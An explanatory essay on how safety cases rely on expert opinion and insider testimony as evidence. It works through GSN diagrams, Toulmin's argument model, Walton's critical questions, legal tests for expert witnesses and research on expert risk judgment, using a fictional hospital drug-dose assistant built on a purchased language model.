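# Expert opinion and privileged knowledge as evidence in safety cases

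## Safety cases and what they take on someone's word

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. The car industry, healthcare and high-rise building adopted them later. Since 2024, people who work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have taken a good deal of interest in safety cases, and two frontier developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have included them in their safety frameworks.

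The developer or operator of a system usually writes its safety case. The readers are regulators, independent assessors, buyers and managers, most of whom did none of the design or testing. Engineers in the older industries keep the case up to date from the first design work until they retire the system, and they use the term "paper safety" for a case that has become a formality. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for frontier AI tend to cover only the moment of deployment, when the developer tests the finished model, finds nothing alarming and concludes that it is safe to release. They point out that in aerospace, a system is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. If they are right, anyone who buys a model instead of training one can learn what happened during development only from someone who was there.

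### Claims, arguments and evidence items

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe three kinds of component in a safety case. A claim is a true or false statement about a property of some object. An argument is the rule that links what the reader already knows or assumes to the claim. Evidence is data, test results or another artefact that supplies "facts that can be trusted" in direct support of a claim. An evidence item is one such artefact, such as a test report or certificate, which the safety case's author cites at the bottom of the case. Lee and colleagues do not say in their definition of evidence who trusts these facts, or why.

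A fictional hospital wants to give its staff a drug-dose assistant. A clinician types in the drug and the patient's details, the assistant suggests a dose, and a clinician checks every suggestion before acting on it. The hospital built the assistant on a language model bought from a supplier. The hospital claims in its safety case that dangerous dose advice is rare enough for supervised use. It cites four pieces of evidence: an estimate by a panel of clinicians of how often the advice will be dangerous, the supplier's statement on the model's training data and testing, a report by an outside evaluator, and test scores that a second language model assigned to the assistant's answers.

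Engineers often draw such an argument as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, is a graphical notation for the purpose that began at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its rules are now in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the work of a group within the Safety-Critical Systems Club. A rectangle, the "goal", holds a claim. A parallelogram, the "strategy", holds a short description of how lower goals support a higher one. A circle, the "solution", holds a reference to an evidence item, and a "context" symbol holds information that fixes what a claim means. Arrows join them. In words, the hospital's diagram would run like this:

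- Goal G1: Dangerous dose advice is rare enough for supervised use.
  - Context C1: In supervised use, a clinician checks every suggested dose before acting on it.
  - Strategy S1: Argument from four bodies of evidence about the assistant.
    - Goal G2: The clinicians' panel estimates that dangerous advice is rare. Solution Sn1: panel estimate.
    - Goal G3: The supplier states that its training data and testing were adequate. Solution Sn2: supplier's statement.
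    - Goal G4: The outside evaluator reports few dangerous answers. Solution Sn3: evaluation report.
    - Goal G5: The second model scored nearly all test answers as safe. Solution Sn4: table of scores.

The circles hold noun phrases because the working group's rules put claims in the rectangles, not in the solutions. The group also recommends that the goal directly above a solution assert a property of the evidence item, as G2 to G5 do. The arrows from G1 through the strategy to these goals mean that if the lower goals are true, they are sufficient to establish G1. But all four lower goals could be true as written while the assistant suggests dangerous doses every day. The panel did give that estimate and the supplier did make that statement, but the diagram contains no reason to believe either of them.

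Authors can word the lower goals in a way that hides this gap. In one of the working group's examples, the claim that the design of a factory press provides adequate protection features rests directly on a circle marked "Inspection Report". A reader who accepts the claim takes the word of the person who inspected the press and wrote down a judgment, but the diagram does not show that person. The working group states that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth. It also provides an optional symbol, a small solid square on an arrow or a circle, to mark where the author has written a separate argument for confidence. That argument could give a reason to believe the inspector, but an author who never thought of the inspector as a source will not think to add one.

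### Toulmin's model

The early developers of GSN borrowed a good deal from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who asked in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) what a person must produce when someone challenges an assertion. If the challenger asks "What have you got to go on?", the person must supply data, which Toulmin later renamed the grounds. If the challenger accepts the grounds but asks "How do you get there?", the person must supply a general rule, rather than more facts, that justifies the step from grounds to claim. Toulmin called this rule the warrant. In his best-known example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, the ground is that he was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject.

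A challenger can then ask why anyone should accept the warrant. The backing answers this question, and in Harry's case it is the nationality statutes. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) sets out the complete model, which also includes a qualifier, such as "presumably", and conditions of rebuttal. These are circumstances in which the warrant would not apply, such as Harry's parents having been aliens.

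The branch of the hospital's diagram that runs through G2 can be analysed in the same way. The claim is that dangerous advice is rare, and the ground is that a panel of clinicians estimated it to be rare. The warrant is roughly that when experienced clinicians who have studied a dosing tool judge its dangerous errors to be rare, we can accept that they are. For backing, the hospital would need reason to think that such panels are usually right, perhaps a comparison of earlier panels' estimates with the incidents that hospitals later recorded. The claim should be qualified with "presumably", and one condition of rebuttal would be that the panel saw only easy cases.

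Toulmin remarks that people appeal to their data explicitly and to their warrants implicitly. GSN makes it easy to do the same. Every evidence item gets its own circle, but the working group allows authors to leave a strategy out of the diagram where the step seems clear enough. Even when an author includes a strategy, a phrase such as "argument from four bodies of evidence" describes a layout and contains no rule that a reader could dispute.

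One of Toulmin's examples has the same gap. A prosecutor claims that Wilkinson broke the Road Traffic Acts. The data are that two policemen are prepared to testify that they timed him at 45 miles an hour in a built-up area. The warrant is that someone proved to have driven at more than 30 miles an hour in a built-up area can be found to have committed an offence. The warrant requires a proven speed, but the prosecutor has only two people's account of one, so the court must first believe the policemen. Toulmin acknowledges that a challenger may dispute the facts and that a preliminary argument must then settle them, but he sets this complication aside. In a safety case, most of the doubt is often about the preliminary argument.

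The kind of backing a warrant needs also varies with the subject. In Toulmin's examples, the rule that a whale will be a mammal rests on a system of classification, the rule about Bermudans rests on law, and the rule that a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim rests on statistics. The hospital's four warrants differ about as much. A record of accurate estimates might back the rule for the panel, but not the rule for the second model. The natural backing for that rule is a comparison of the model's scores with those that pharmacists gave to the same answers.

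### Testimony, schemes and defeaters

Testimony is any assertion that a reader accepts because of who makes it, not because the reader has checked it. A signed certificate, a remark in a meeting and an AI model's verdict can all be testimony. Whether they are depends partly on the reader. A pharmacist who reruns an evaluator's tests has seen the results herself, but when she reports them to the hospital's board, the board is taking her word for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes testimony as an indispensable source of knowledge and leaves open whether our justification for believing it reduces to perception, memory and inference. Whatever the answer for everyday talk, a reader of a safety case can fairly ask for reasons to believe the testimony in it.

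An argumentation scheme is a common pattern of reasoning with set premises, whose conclusion stands until someone successfully challenges it. Verheij finds a strong analogy between Toulmin's warrants and the schemes that the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton described, since both allow inferences that can have exceptions. Two schemes cover most testimony. In an argument from expert opinion, the reader accepts a claim because an expert in the relevant field asserts it. In an argument from position to know, the reader accepts a claim because its source had access to the facts, whether or not the source is an expert.

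A critical question is a standard question, attached to a scheme, that exposes one way the argument can fail. For expert opinion, an obvious critical question is whether the supposed expert is an expert in the field.

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of a claim, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If the hospital's incident log showed a dangerous suggestion every week, the log would rebut G1. If the hospital instead learned that the supplier issues the same statement with every model, whatever the test results, this would be no sign that the assistant is dangerous. But it would undercut the argument through G3, because the supplier would have issued the same statement if the testing had been poor.

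Much of the trouble with testimony is undercutting, meaning that the problem lies in the inference drawn from the evidence. GSN has had a way to draw such challenges since its 2021 version. A dashed arrow marks a challenge to an element or to the link between two elements, and a cross marks whatever the challenge defeats. The working group warns that reviewers can easily challenge a valid evidence item when they should challenge the inference drawn from it. The supplier's statement, for example, is a genuine document, so a challenge to its authenticity would fail.

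### The testimony in the dose assistant's case

None of the four evidence items looks like hearsay. The panel's estimate, for example, is a number, perhaps with a range, that a reader could mistake for an observed error rate. But nobody counted errors to get it, and the hospital accepts it because it takes the panel's members to be experts.

The supplier's statement is a formal document, and the hospital can check that the right company signed it. The hospital cannot check the content, because the supplier holds the training data and the test records. The warrant for relying on the statement is that the supplier was in a position to know and has reported accurately. Lee and colleagues add that the maker of a purchased language model may update it outside the control of whoever owns the system built on it, so even an accurate statement may describe a model that the hospital no longer runs.

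An outside evaluator's report comes closest to ordinary engineering evidence, because the evaluator ran tests and counted failures. But the hospital has only a report of those measurements. To rely on it, the hospital must believe that the evaluator ran the tests as described, on the right version, and knew which answers would be unsafe for a patient to follow.

Each score from the second language model is a judgment about whether the dose in one answer was safe, so the hospital needs grounds for believing the model's judgments about doses. These scores are the easiest evidence to mistake for instrument readings, because they arrive as a column of figures ready for averaging.

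Labels for types of evidence will not reliably show which items rest on testimony. Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence for AI safety cases: expert-driven, empirical, mechanistic, comparative, formal, operational and model-based. Most readers would put the panel's estimate under "expert-driven" and the evaluator's counts under "empirical". Lee and colleagues intend the families to overlap, so this is not a fault in the scheme, but a reviewer who looked for testimony only under "expert-driven" would find one of the four items.

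### Why a ban on testimony would fail

No reader can personally check all the evidence in a safety case. *Epistemic Dependence*, by the philosopher John Hardwig (1985), gives the general reasons: there is too much relevant evidence, much of it is open only to people with long specialised training, and life is too short. His main illustration is a particle physics experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator, published in a report with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and improvements to the accelerator, and about 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. One of the five groups that analysed the results spent roughly 60 more on about a third of the data. Hardwig reports that many of the authors would not know how a given number in their own article was arrived at. Scientists also don't usually repeat one another's experiments unless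 the result is important and something about it seems wrong.

In Hardwig's account, B instead has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe a proposition. B's belief in the proposition can be rational even if B has not done the inquiry, could not do it, and does not understand A's evidence, provided that B has good reason to think A did the necessary work. But finding out about A's evidence does not strengthen the case for the proposition, and Hardwig adds a condition that is very important for safety cases: a chain of such appeals is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. On this view, the evaluator's report gives the hospital grounds for believing the evaluator, but only the people who ran the tests have the evidence about the assistant. Hardwig expects some philosophers to object that this use of the word "evidence" is too narrow. He replies that B's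 reasons depend on A's however the word is used, and that most of his argument needs only this.

Hardwig concludes that a rational layman will usually defer to the experts rather than make up his own mind. A safety assessor should probably not go that far, since an assessor is seldom a complete layman and can withhold approval. But Hardwig also grants that a person can choose where to be independent. The hospital could have its pharmacists mark a sample of the answers that the second model scored, and so check part of that evidence item for itself. It cannot check the supplier's training data this way, but Hardwig accepts refusing to defer when the source has an interest in the outcome, is lying, will not admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. He thinks these grounds matter more to outsiders than to fellow experts, who can test the argument directly. The hospital is an outsider to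 the supplier's testing, so it can fairly ask how much the supplier stood to gain from the sale.

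## The two argument schemes and their critical questions

By 2007, researchers recognised about 65 argumentation schemes. The standard wording of the two that matter most for testimony comes from Walton's *Appeal to Expert Opinion* (1997) and from *Argumentation Schemes* (2008), a handbook he wrote with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno.

### Argument from expert opinion

Walton (2007), in *Visualization tools, argumentation schemes and expert opinion evidence in law*, restates the 1997 version of the scheme. In substance it runs:

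- Major premise: Source E is an expert in a subject domain D, and proposition A belongs to D.
- Minor premise: E asserts that A is true (or false).
- Conclusion: We may plausibly take A to be true (or false).

In the 2008 handbook, the conclusion is simply that A is true. The older wording is better for a safety case because it keeps Toulmin's "presumably" in the conclusion, where an author is less likely to drop it. Both versions link the premises to the conclusion through an unstated generalisation that an expert's assertions within the domain are plausible, subject to exceptions. Walton identifies this generalisation with Toulmin's warrant.

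Six critical questions go with the scheme:

1. Expertise: how credible is E as an expert source?
2. Field: does E's expertise lie in the field to which A belongs?
3. Opinion: what did E actually assert that implies A?
4. Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable?
5. Consistency: does A agree with what other experts assert?
6. Backup evidence: does E have evidence for the assertion?

Godden and Walton (2006), in *Argument from Expert Opinion as Legal Evidence*, break these into smaller questions that a reviewer could put to a real source. On expertise, they ask about the expert's job and employer, qualifications, standing among peers, record of experience and publications. The hospital could answer all of these for its panel of clinicians in a page or two. On field, which is harder, they ask how close the expert's field is to the one at issue and whether an expert in a fast-moving field has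 kept up with it. A clinician with twenty years of prescribing knows which doses harm patients, but prescribing gives little practice in judging how often a language model will suggest such a dose, which is partly a question about software.

Under the opinion question, a reviewer checks whether the expert said A, and whether someone dropped a qualification or combined one expert's premise with another's. Makuła (2022), in *The Devil is in the Framework*, imagines a speaker who reports that a doctor says COVID-19 vaccines are unsafe. In the worst version, the doctor is a paediatrician who said only that she was not sure they were safe for children. Botting (2018), in *Two Types of Arguments from Position to Know*, proposes that testimony cannot justify a stronger attitude in the person relying on it than the expert expressed, which would rule out the speaker's report. By the same rule, if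 the clinicians wrote "probably rare, judging by the cases we saw", the hospital may not shorten this to "rare".

Under the consistency question, Godden and Walton ask whether the field generally accepts A and, if it doesn't, whether the expert can explain why. Under the backup evidence question, they ask what the expert relied on, whether she can account for physical evidence that others have reported, and whether anyone could test her opinion.

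The remaining sub-questions are about bias, honesty and conscientiousness, and Walton's publications differ over where they belong. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, lists them under expertise, citing page 217 of the 1997 book. Godden and Walton had listed the same three under trustworthiness. Walton's 2007 paper also treats bias as part of trustworthiness, citing page 215 of the same book. Trustworthiness is the more sensible place, since a highly skilled pharmacologist can still be biased by payments from a manufacturer. The choice also affects the burden of proof, because in the computer model that Walton later adopted, the party relying on an expert has to establish her expertise, while a critic has to establish that she is unreliable.

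### Argument from position to know

Walton's other scheme runs:

- Major premise: Source S is in a position to know whether A is true.
- Minor premise: S asserts that A is true (or false).
- Conclusion: A is true (or false).

The argument from position to know has three critical questions. Is the source S in a position to know whether the claim A is true? Is S honest and reliable? Did S really assert A?

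The list is shorter because it has no counterpart to the consistency and backup evidence questions. It suits a passer-by telling a visitor where the station is better than it suits a supplier describing its own testing. Test records should support the supplier's statement, and a former employee might contradict it, so a reviewer of a safety case has good reason to borrow both missing questions from the other scheme.

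The honesty question also covers too much. In his 2007 paper, Walton describes a finer division by Schum and Morris, who write on witness testimony. Competence, in their division, covers whether a witness could observe the event and understood what she observed. Credibility covers her truthfulness, her objectivity and how well she could perceive what happened. They warn that people often draw bad inferences by confusing the two. For example, an honest technician might watch an entire dosing test without realising that the assistant had failed it.

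### Skill and access

Botting discusses expert opinion under the heading of position to know. Mizrahi (2019), in *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?*, objects that the 2008 handbook treats these as separate schemes, since a source in a position to know need not be an expert. The separation is useful because an expert contributes skill in drawing conclusions, often from facts that other people could look up, while an insider contributes access to facts that others cannot look up and may have no special skill in interpreting them.

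American evidence law makes a similar distinction. Godden and Walton explain that an ordinary witness may report what she saw, heard or did, but generally may not give an opinion about what it means. An expert may draw inferences, even from material she knows only second-hand, such as a laboratory report.

A source can have skill, access, both or neither:

| | Access to the facts | No access to the facts |
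|---|---|---|
| Skill in drawing conclusions | The supplier's test engineer, who ran the dosing tests, judges that the remaining errors are harmless. Both schemes apply. | A clinician reads a description of the assistant and estimates how often its advice will be dangerous. Only expert opinion applies. |
| No such skill | The supplier's records clerk states which documents went into the training data. Only position to know applies. | A salesman assures the hospital that the model is safe for dosing. Neither scheme applies. |

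A reviewer should press the trustworthiness question hardest with the test engineer. She looks like the ideal source, but people usually gain that much access by working for the maker. The clinician has less reason to slant her judgment, but also less information to base it on. The salesman's assurance can at most lead the hospital to someone who has the evidence, as Hardwig requires.

Sorting assertions into the table is safer than sorting people. The drafters of the American rules amended Rule 701 in 2000 to separate expert from lay testimony, whoever gives it, after parties began presenting expert conclusions through witnesses they had called as lay witnesses. The supplier's statement should be divided in the same way. "Our training data and testing were adequate" combines a report that the supplier carried out certain tests, which it was in a position to know, with a judgment that those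 tests were enough. For a dosing assistant, that judgment requires clinical skill, which the supplier may not have. The hospital should write these as two goals in its diagram and ask different questions about each.

### Who has to prove what

In their 2006 paper, Godden and Walton hold that when a challenger asks any of the six questions, the argument is unacceptable until its proponent (the party who put it forward) gives a satisfactory answer. The challenger needs no evidence to ask. On their view, if a reviewer simply asks whether the hospital's panel is biased, the hospital must answer and may not wait for evidence of bias.

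Walton's 2014 paper takes a different line, and it tells how the change came about. In 2001 Chris Reed asked him whether critical questions could appear as statements in an argument diagram. Walton replied that he could not see how, because some questions defeat an argument merely by being asked, while others have no effect unless the challenger backs them with evidence. Carneades, a computer system for modelling arguments that Thomas Gordon developed partly with Walton, solves the problem one question at a time. It turns the questions into three kinds of premise:

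- The ordinary premises are that E is an expert in the domain, that A belongs to the domain, and that E asserts A. The audience has to accept all three before the argument counts.
- The assumption is that E has evidence for A. It holds until somebody questions it, and then the proponent has to produce some evidence or the argument fails.
- The exceptions are that E is personally unreliable and that A conflicts with what other experts assert. Neither affects the argument until a challenger supports it with evidence.

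Walton illustrates the exceptions with two experts, Bob and Bill, who have both given evidence. Bob asserts A and Bill asserts not-A, so their arguments cancel each other out. If a critic merely alleges that Bill is untrustworthy, the deadlock remains. If the critic adds that Bill has lied in the past, this undercuts Bill's argument, and Bob's argument then establishes A.

Carneades can also break a deadlock by applying a standard of proof. Each argument carries a weight that the audience assigns. Under the default standard, preponderance of the evidence, the heaviest argument for A must outweigh the heaviest argument against it. For "clear and convincing evidence", the heaviest argument for A must also exceed a threshold α and outweigh the heaviest argument against it by more than a margin β. To prove A beyond reasonable doubt, the proponent must meet those conditions, and the heaviest argument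 against A must weigh less than a threshold γ. One credible dissenting expert can therefore block a safety claim under this last standard however many experts support it, because further support does not reduce the weight of the dissent.

Walton's real example is a Greek statue that the Getty Museum bought in 1985 for seven million dollars. Stanley Margolis, a geologist, concluded from the chemistry of the marble surface that it must have aged over many centuries, so a forger could not have made the statue. His argument failed because Miriam Kastner, a marine chemist, produced the same kind of change artificially in a laboratory in the 1990s, not because doubters asked whether he was sure. Other evidence for the statue's authenticity was already weak, including a letter dated 1952 with a postcode that did not exist until 1972. The museum's label came to read "Greek, about 530 BC, or modern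 forgery".

### Burdens in a safety case

Walton's treatment of backup evidence suits safety cases well. If a reviewer asks what the panel based its estimate on and the hospital has no answer, the estimate should carry no weight. But an assumption in Carneades holds until someone questions it, and people may read a safety case long after the panel has dispersed. The hospital should therefore explain the basis for the estimate before anyone asks. Walton calls an argument that answers an objection in advance "proleptic", and safety cases should normally include such arguments.

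The exceptions suit safety cases less well. Presuming that experts are reliable is reasonable when either side could find out otherwise. But the hospital knows who chose the clinicians, what it paid them and whether any of them had recommended buying the assistant, while a reviewer usually knows none of this. A reviewer who has to bring evidence of bias must find it in the hospital's own files. Disagreement raises the same problem, because the hospital would know if a clinician had left the panel in protest and the reviewer probably would not.

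Independence rules in safety engineering reverse the burden of proof. Where a rule requires an independent assessor, the party relying on the assessment must show in advance that the assessor is sufficiently separate from the people who built the system, even if there is no evidence that the assessor has made a biased judgment.

Walton's exceptions still have some merit. If a reviewer could suspend a safety case just by asking whether an expert is honest, they could do so indefinitely, since no one can prove a lifetime of honesty. The trustworthiness question is easier to manage if we divide it. The hospital should have to disclose its experts' financial interests and employment, and how it chose them, without being asked, because these are matters of record. A reviewer who alleges dishonesty or carelessness should have to cite an instance, as with Bill. On consistency, the hospital should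 state whom it consulted and who disagreed. A reviewer who then claims wider disagreement can fairly be required to name the dissenters.

Even full disclosure of an expert's interests answers only part of the bias question, because it does not reveal cognitive biases. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues from empirical studies that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices. A clinician with no stake in the assistant might still overrate it because the first ten answers she saw happened to be good.

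### The courts' tests for expert witnesses

American courts combine both burdens in two stages. Godden and Walton explain that the party calling an expert must first satisfy the judge, on a preponderance of the evidence, that the testimony is admissible. The opponent only has to raise a criterion for admissibility to make that party answer it. Once the jury hears the testimony, the opponent attacks it with cross-examination and contrary evidence. A safety case could work similarly, requiring a minimum file on every expert before anyone weighs what the expert said.

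The courts have changed their rules for what belongs in such a file. In *Frye* (1923), a court in the District of Columbia excluded the results of an early lie detector based on blood pressure, because the method had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. A judge with no scientific training can apply this test fairly easily, but it excludes sound new methods and admits old ones that nobody has examined carefully. The judge must also decide whose acceptance counts. For the dose assistant, pharmacists and machine-learning engineers might disagree about whether to accept a method.

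The Federal Rules of Evidence of 1975 replaced general acceptance with relevance and, by implication, reliability, although many courts kept applying *Frye*. The Supreme Court settled the matter in *Daubert* (1993), a dispute over whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. It suggested that judges consider whether the theory or technique can be tested and has been, its known or potential error rate, peer review and publication, and general acceptance. Commentators add another factor from the case, whether standards control the technique's use. In *Kumho Tire* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to assess reliability to experts whose knowledge comes from experience, giving the example of a perfume tester who can tell 140 odours apart at a sniff. Rule 702, as amended in 2000, requires sufficient facts or data, reliable methods, and reliable application of those methods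 to the case.

None of the *Daubert* factors is compulsory. Godden and Walton conclude that a party can respond to a factor by meeting it, or by showing that it is irrelevant to this kind of expertise or that other strengths outweigh the failure to meet it. A hospital could fairly reply that its clinicians' lack of publications is weak evidence of whether they can recognise a dangerous dose.

Godden and Walton find close matches between three of these factors and their own sub-questions: testability corresponds to a sub-question on backup evidence, peer review to one on expertise, and general acceptance to one on consistency. They offer no match for the error rate. The nearest item on their list is the expert's "record of experience", but an experienced expert can still have a high error rate.

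### Are arguments from expert opinion weak?

Mizrahi (2013), in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*, bases his objection on error rates. He reduces the scheme to a single premise, "Expert E says that p", and the conclusion "p". He considers cases where nobody yet knows whether p is true and the expert's word is the only reason to accept it. He says such an argument is weak unless the expert's saying so makes p significantly more likely to be true, and research on expertise shows that it does not.

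Mizrahi's main evidence is Philip Tetlock's long-term study of predictions by academics, economists, policymakers and journalists, who did only slightly better than chance and much worse than decision procedures. He also cites Freedman's survey of expert error, in which roughly two-thirds of findings in top medical journals were rejected within a few years and one diagnosis in 12 was wrong enough to risk serious harm. In another study he cites, senior physicians predicted elderly patients' wishes about end-of-life care no better than interns did. He argues that nobody would trust a watch that was right 55 per cent of the time, so we should not trust experts who do about as well.

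He anticipates the reply that experts are the best we have. At Cook County Hospital, emergency staff examined patients with chest pain, sometimes using their own judgment and sometimes a decision procedure. With the procedure, they were 70 per cent better at recognising patients who were not having a heart attack, and they correctly diagnosed 95 per cent of those who were.

Much of this evidence is too weak to support the conclusion. If one diagnosis in 12 is dangerously wrong, the other 11 are not, and a person choosing at random among dozens of illnesses would do far worse. Botting points out that experts who do no better than non-experts may still do better than chance. Mizrahi replies that a novice can only guess and so has an even chance of being right. But this holds only for yes-or-no questions about which the novice knows nothing, and an intern is hardly a novice in medicine.

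Mizrahi also sometimes requires an expert's opinion to be more likely true than false, and sometimes, as in a 2016 reply to a critic, to be significantly more likely true than a non-expert's. If an engineer's warning raises the probability of a rare fault from one in a thousand to one in three, the warning is strong evidence, even though the fault is probably absent.

Walton replies that Mizrahi attacked a version of the scheme that leaves out most of its premises. The one-premise version describes how people leap to conclusions, and ignoring the critical questions is what makes an appeal to authority fallacious. This reply works well against Mizrahi's own examples. He cites an FBI estimate that counterfeiting costs American businesses $200–250 billion a year, for which the FBI had no record of a source or method. A reviewer who asked for backup evidence would have suspended that argument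 at once. He also cites the two electrochemists who announced in 1989 that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. The field question would have raised doubt about the appeal to their expertise, and the consistency question would have defeated it once other laboratories failed to repeat the result.

Walton has less to say about Tetlock's forecasters, many of whom could probably have given good answers about their credentials, field and reasons. He says that the rule connecting expert assertion to truth is a default that we accept until we have reason not to, rather than a deductive or statistical rule. But a default needs some justification, and this one would have none in a field where experts did no better than chance. Botting rejects Mizrahi's conclusion but agrees with Mizrahi on this point, and cannot see how Walton could deny it. Lumer complains more broadly that Walton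 never developed his schemes systematically to lead people to true beliefs, and that many of them are therefore fallacious by that measure.

Seidel (2014), in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*, replies that Mizrahi confuses being an expert with being taken for one. The FBI example shows only that people wrongly took the FBI for an authority on counterfeiting losses. On one common definition, an expert knows more truths about a subject than almost anyone else, so people who do no better than chance are not experts. Seidel sees the danger that no study could count against experts if every failure disqualified the people who failed. The reply also helps a safety assessor very little, because a safety case can cite only people whom someone takes to be experts. This definition therefore moves the doubt from the inference to the major premise without reducing it.

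Seidel is more convincing when he argues that reliability differs between domains and between statements. How well experts forecast a country's politics is weak evidence of how reliably a pharmacist reads a dose. Hinton (2015), in *Mizrahi and Seidel*, thinks the two men argue at cross-purposes over the words "expert" and "opinion". According to Makuła, Hinton would have Mizrahi restate his thesis as one about expert predictions. That narrower thesis is more plausible, but it would still be a problem for the hospital, because its panel is predicting how often a tool will go wrong.

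Makuła concludes that Mizrahi is right but that his thesis is trivial. Mizrahi's definition excludes any argument that mentions the expert's evidence or agreement among experts, so it excludes every case that Walton would call strong and leaves only arguments from an expert's hunch. Makuła's reasoning seems logically correct, but the thesis is less trivial in practice, because a safety case that cites "expert judgment" without further detail fits Mizrahi's definition exactly.

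Mizrahi's demand for evidence of accuracy also remains valid after the replies. Walton's questions would be better with a seventh, similar to *Daubert*'s error rate: how often has this source been right about questions like this one? A record of good prescribing would not answer that question for the hospital's panel, because the panel had to estimate how often software will err. If no relevant record exists, the hospital could follow Cook County's example and look for a procedure that does better than judgment. Its pharmacists could count the dangerous answers in a random sample of the assistant's output.

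## Engineering judgment by a single expert

When nobody has counted failures, a safety case often relies on a statement that begins "in our judgment". Suppose the hospital's chief pharmacist writes: "In our judgment, the clinician's check is an adequate safeguard against the assistant's remaining errors." The word "our" suggests a group, but one person formed this view, and the reader accepts it on her authority. Most of its possible faults fall under two of the critical questions: field (does her expertise cover this matter?) and backup evidence (what does she base the view on?).

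### How a judgment comes about

The pharmacist may have recalled past cases, such as wrong doses that ward staff caught, and decided that the assistant's errors would be similar. She may also have run a causal model in her head, in which the assistant suggests ten times the right dose and the clinician finds the figure odd and corrects it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes fire commanders who combined the two methods. They seldom compared options. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of one course of action and imagined how it would go. If they saw a problem, they changed the plan, and if they couldn't fix the problem, they turned to the next most plausible plan.

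The expert gives a likelihood, a severity or a word such as "adequate". "Adequate" is the hardest to check, because it combines how often errors get past the clinician, how much harm they do, and how much harm is acceptable. The pharmacist has no special authority on the last of these. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), a review of research on expert judgments of safety risk, calls for a clear distinction between experts' estimates and value judgments. It also warns that people interpret phrases such as "medium likelihood" so differently that two experts who choose the same phrase probably mean different things.

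A number is clearer, but it can be influenced by another number the expert has just seen. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which some people are asked whether the average price of a German car is more or less than $100,000, and others whether it is more or less than $30,000. Both groups then estimate the price. Going by earlier results, the first group's estimates should be about $35,000 higher, and its members will deny that the question affected them. If the pharmacist read the supplier's error rate before making her own estimate, it may have influenced hers.

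### Whether experts estimate risk better than other people

Rae and Alexander distinguish two meanings of "expert": someone whose judgment people give extra weight because of qualifications, experience and other signs of authority, and someone who makes especially accurate forecasts. A safety case usually documents an expert's authority with a page of credentials, but it needs the expert to be accurate. Seidel made a similar distinction to defend expert opinion, but Rae and Alexander also ask whether people with authority are more accurate.

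They consider three advantages an expert might have. The first is private information, meaning facts that other people lack, including some the expert uses but can't state. The second is domain knowledge, an understanding of the causes at work, which lets a civil engineer, for example, calculate whether a structure will stand. The third is general forecasting skill, which doesn't depend on the subject. Private information and domain knowledge correspond roughly to access and skill in the table of sources above. General forecasting skill doesn't match any source in the table, since a person could have it without knowing anything about drugs.

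There is little direct evidence on whether experts judge risk more accurately than lay people. An influential early set of studies by Slovic and colleagues suggested that experts judge risk by likelihood and consequence, while lay people are swayed by other features. Critics later pointed out that the "experts" included a geographer, a lawyer and an economist, and that demographic differences could explain the results. Rowe and Wright found similar faults in eight other comparisons of experts with lay people, none of which measured whether anyone's estimates were accurate. The experts disagreed with one another, which suggests that many were wrong.

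In one experiment with known answers, insurance underwriters judged mortality risks of the kind they handled at work and did only slightly better than lay people. According to Rae and Alexander, even this advantage disappears when nobody knows the answer until after the estimate. Experts then give narrower ranges than lay people but are no more accurate. The best evidence for general forecasting skill comes from a large competition that identified people who were repeatedly good at predicting news events. But most of the questions concerned politics, so these people may simply have known a lot about current affairs.

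Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgment plausibly deserves special weight, but only for well-understood local causal mechanisms. In short-term weather forecasting, fire modelling and the analysis of loaded structures, for example, an expert works out a system's future state from its present one. The expert's advantage is greatest when a few physical laws from a single field determine the outcome. Predicting how a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions will affect the temperature is such a task, but predicting how governments will respond is not. By this standard, the pharmacist's judgment deserves extra weight on what a tenfold overdose of a particular drug would do to a patient, but much less on how often a busy clinician will notice such an overdose.

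They argue that experts have no privileged information about safety risk because there are too few past accidents to learn from. This seems right about accident rates, but an engineer who watched a pump fail on the test stand knows something that outsiders don't. Rowe and Wright's eight studies are weak evidence that experts lack accuracy, because they didn't measure it. Experts may still have an advantage over outsiders that nobody has demonstrated.

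Consulting more experts helps to a degree. Rae and Alexander find that averaging several people's estimates is almost always better than picking one person, since errors on opposite sides of the truth partly cancel. If all the experts err in the same direction, the averaged estimate is no more accurate than the experts are on average. Rae and Alexander find no evidence that elaborate methods of combination, such as fuzzy algorithms, neural networks or Bayesian belief networks, forecast risk better than a simple average. More than thirty papers on maritime accidents proposed belief networks that used expert opinion, and none showed an increase in accuracy. The article's published highlights include the unqualified claim that combination methods "do not improve validity", which goes further than the article itself. The next section covers the choice of method for a panel.

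### Regular environments and prompt feedback

Kahneman and Klein ask when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Klein had long admired expert intuition, while Kahneman had spent his career exposing its errors, and they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. They describe skilled intuition as recognizing that something in a situation matches a pattern in memory. In their account, this requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues and the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

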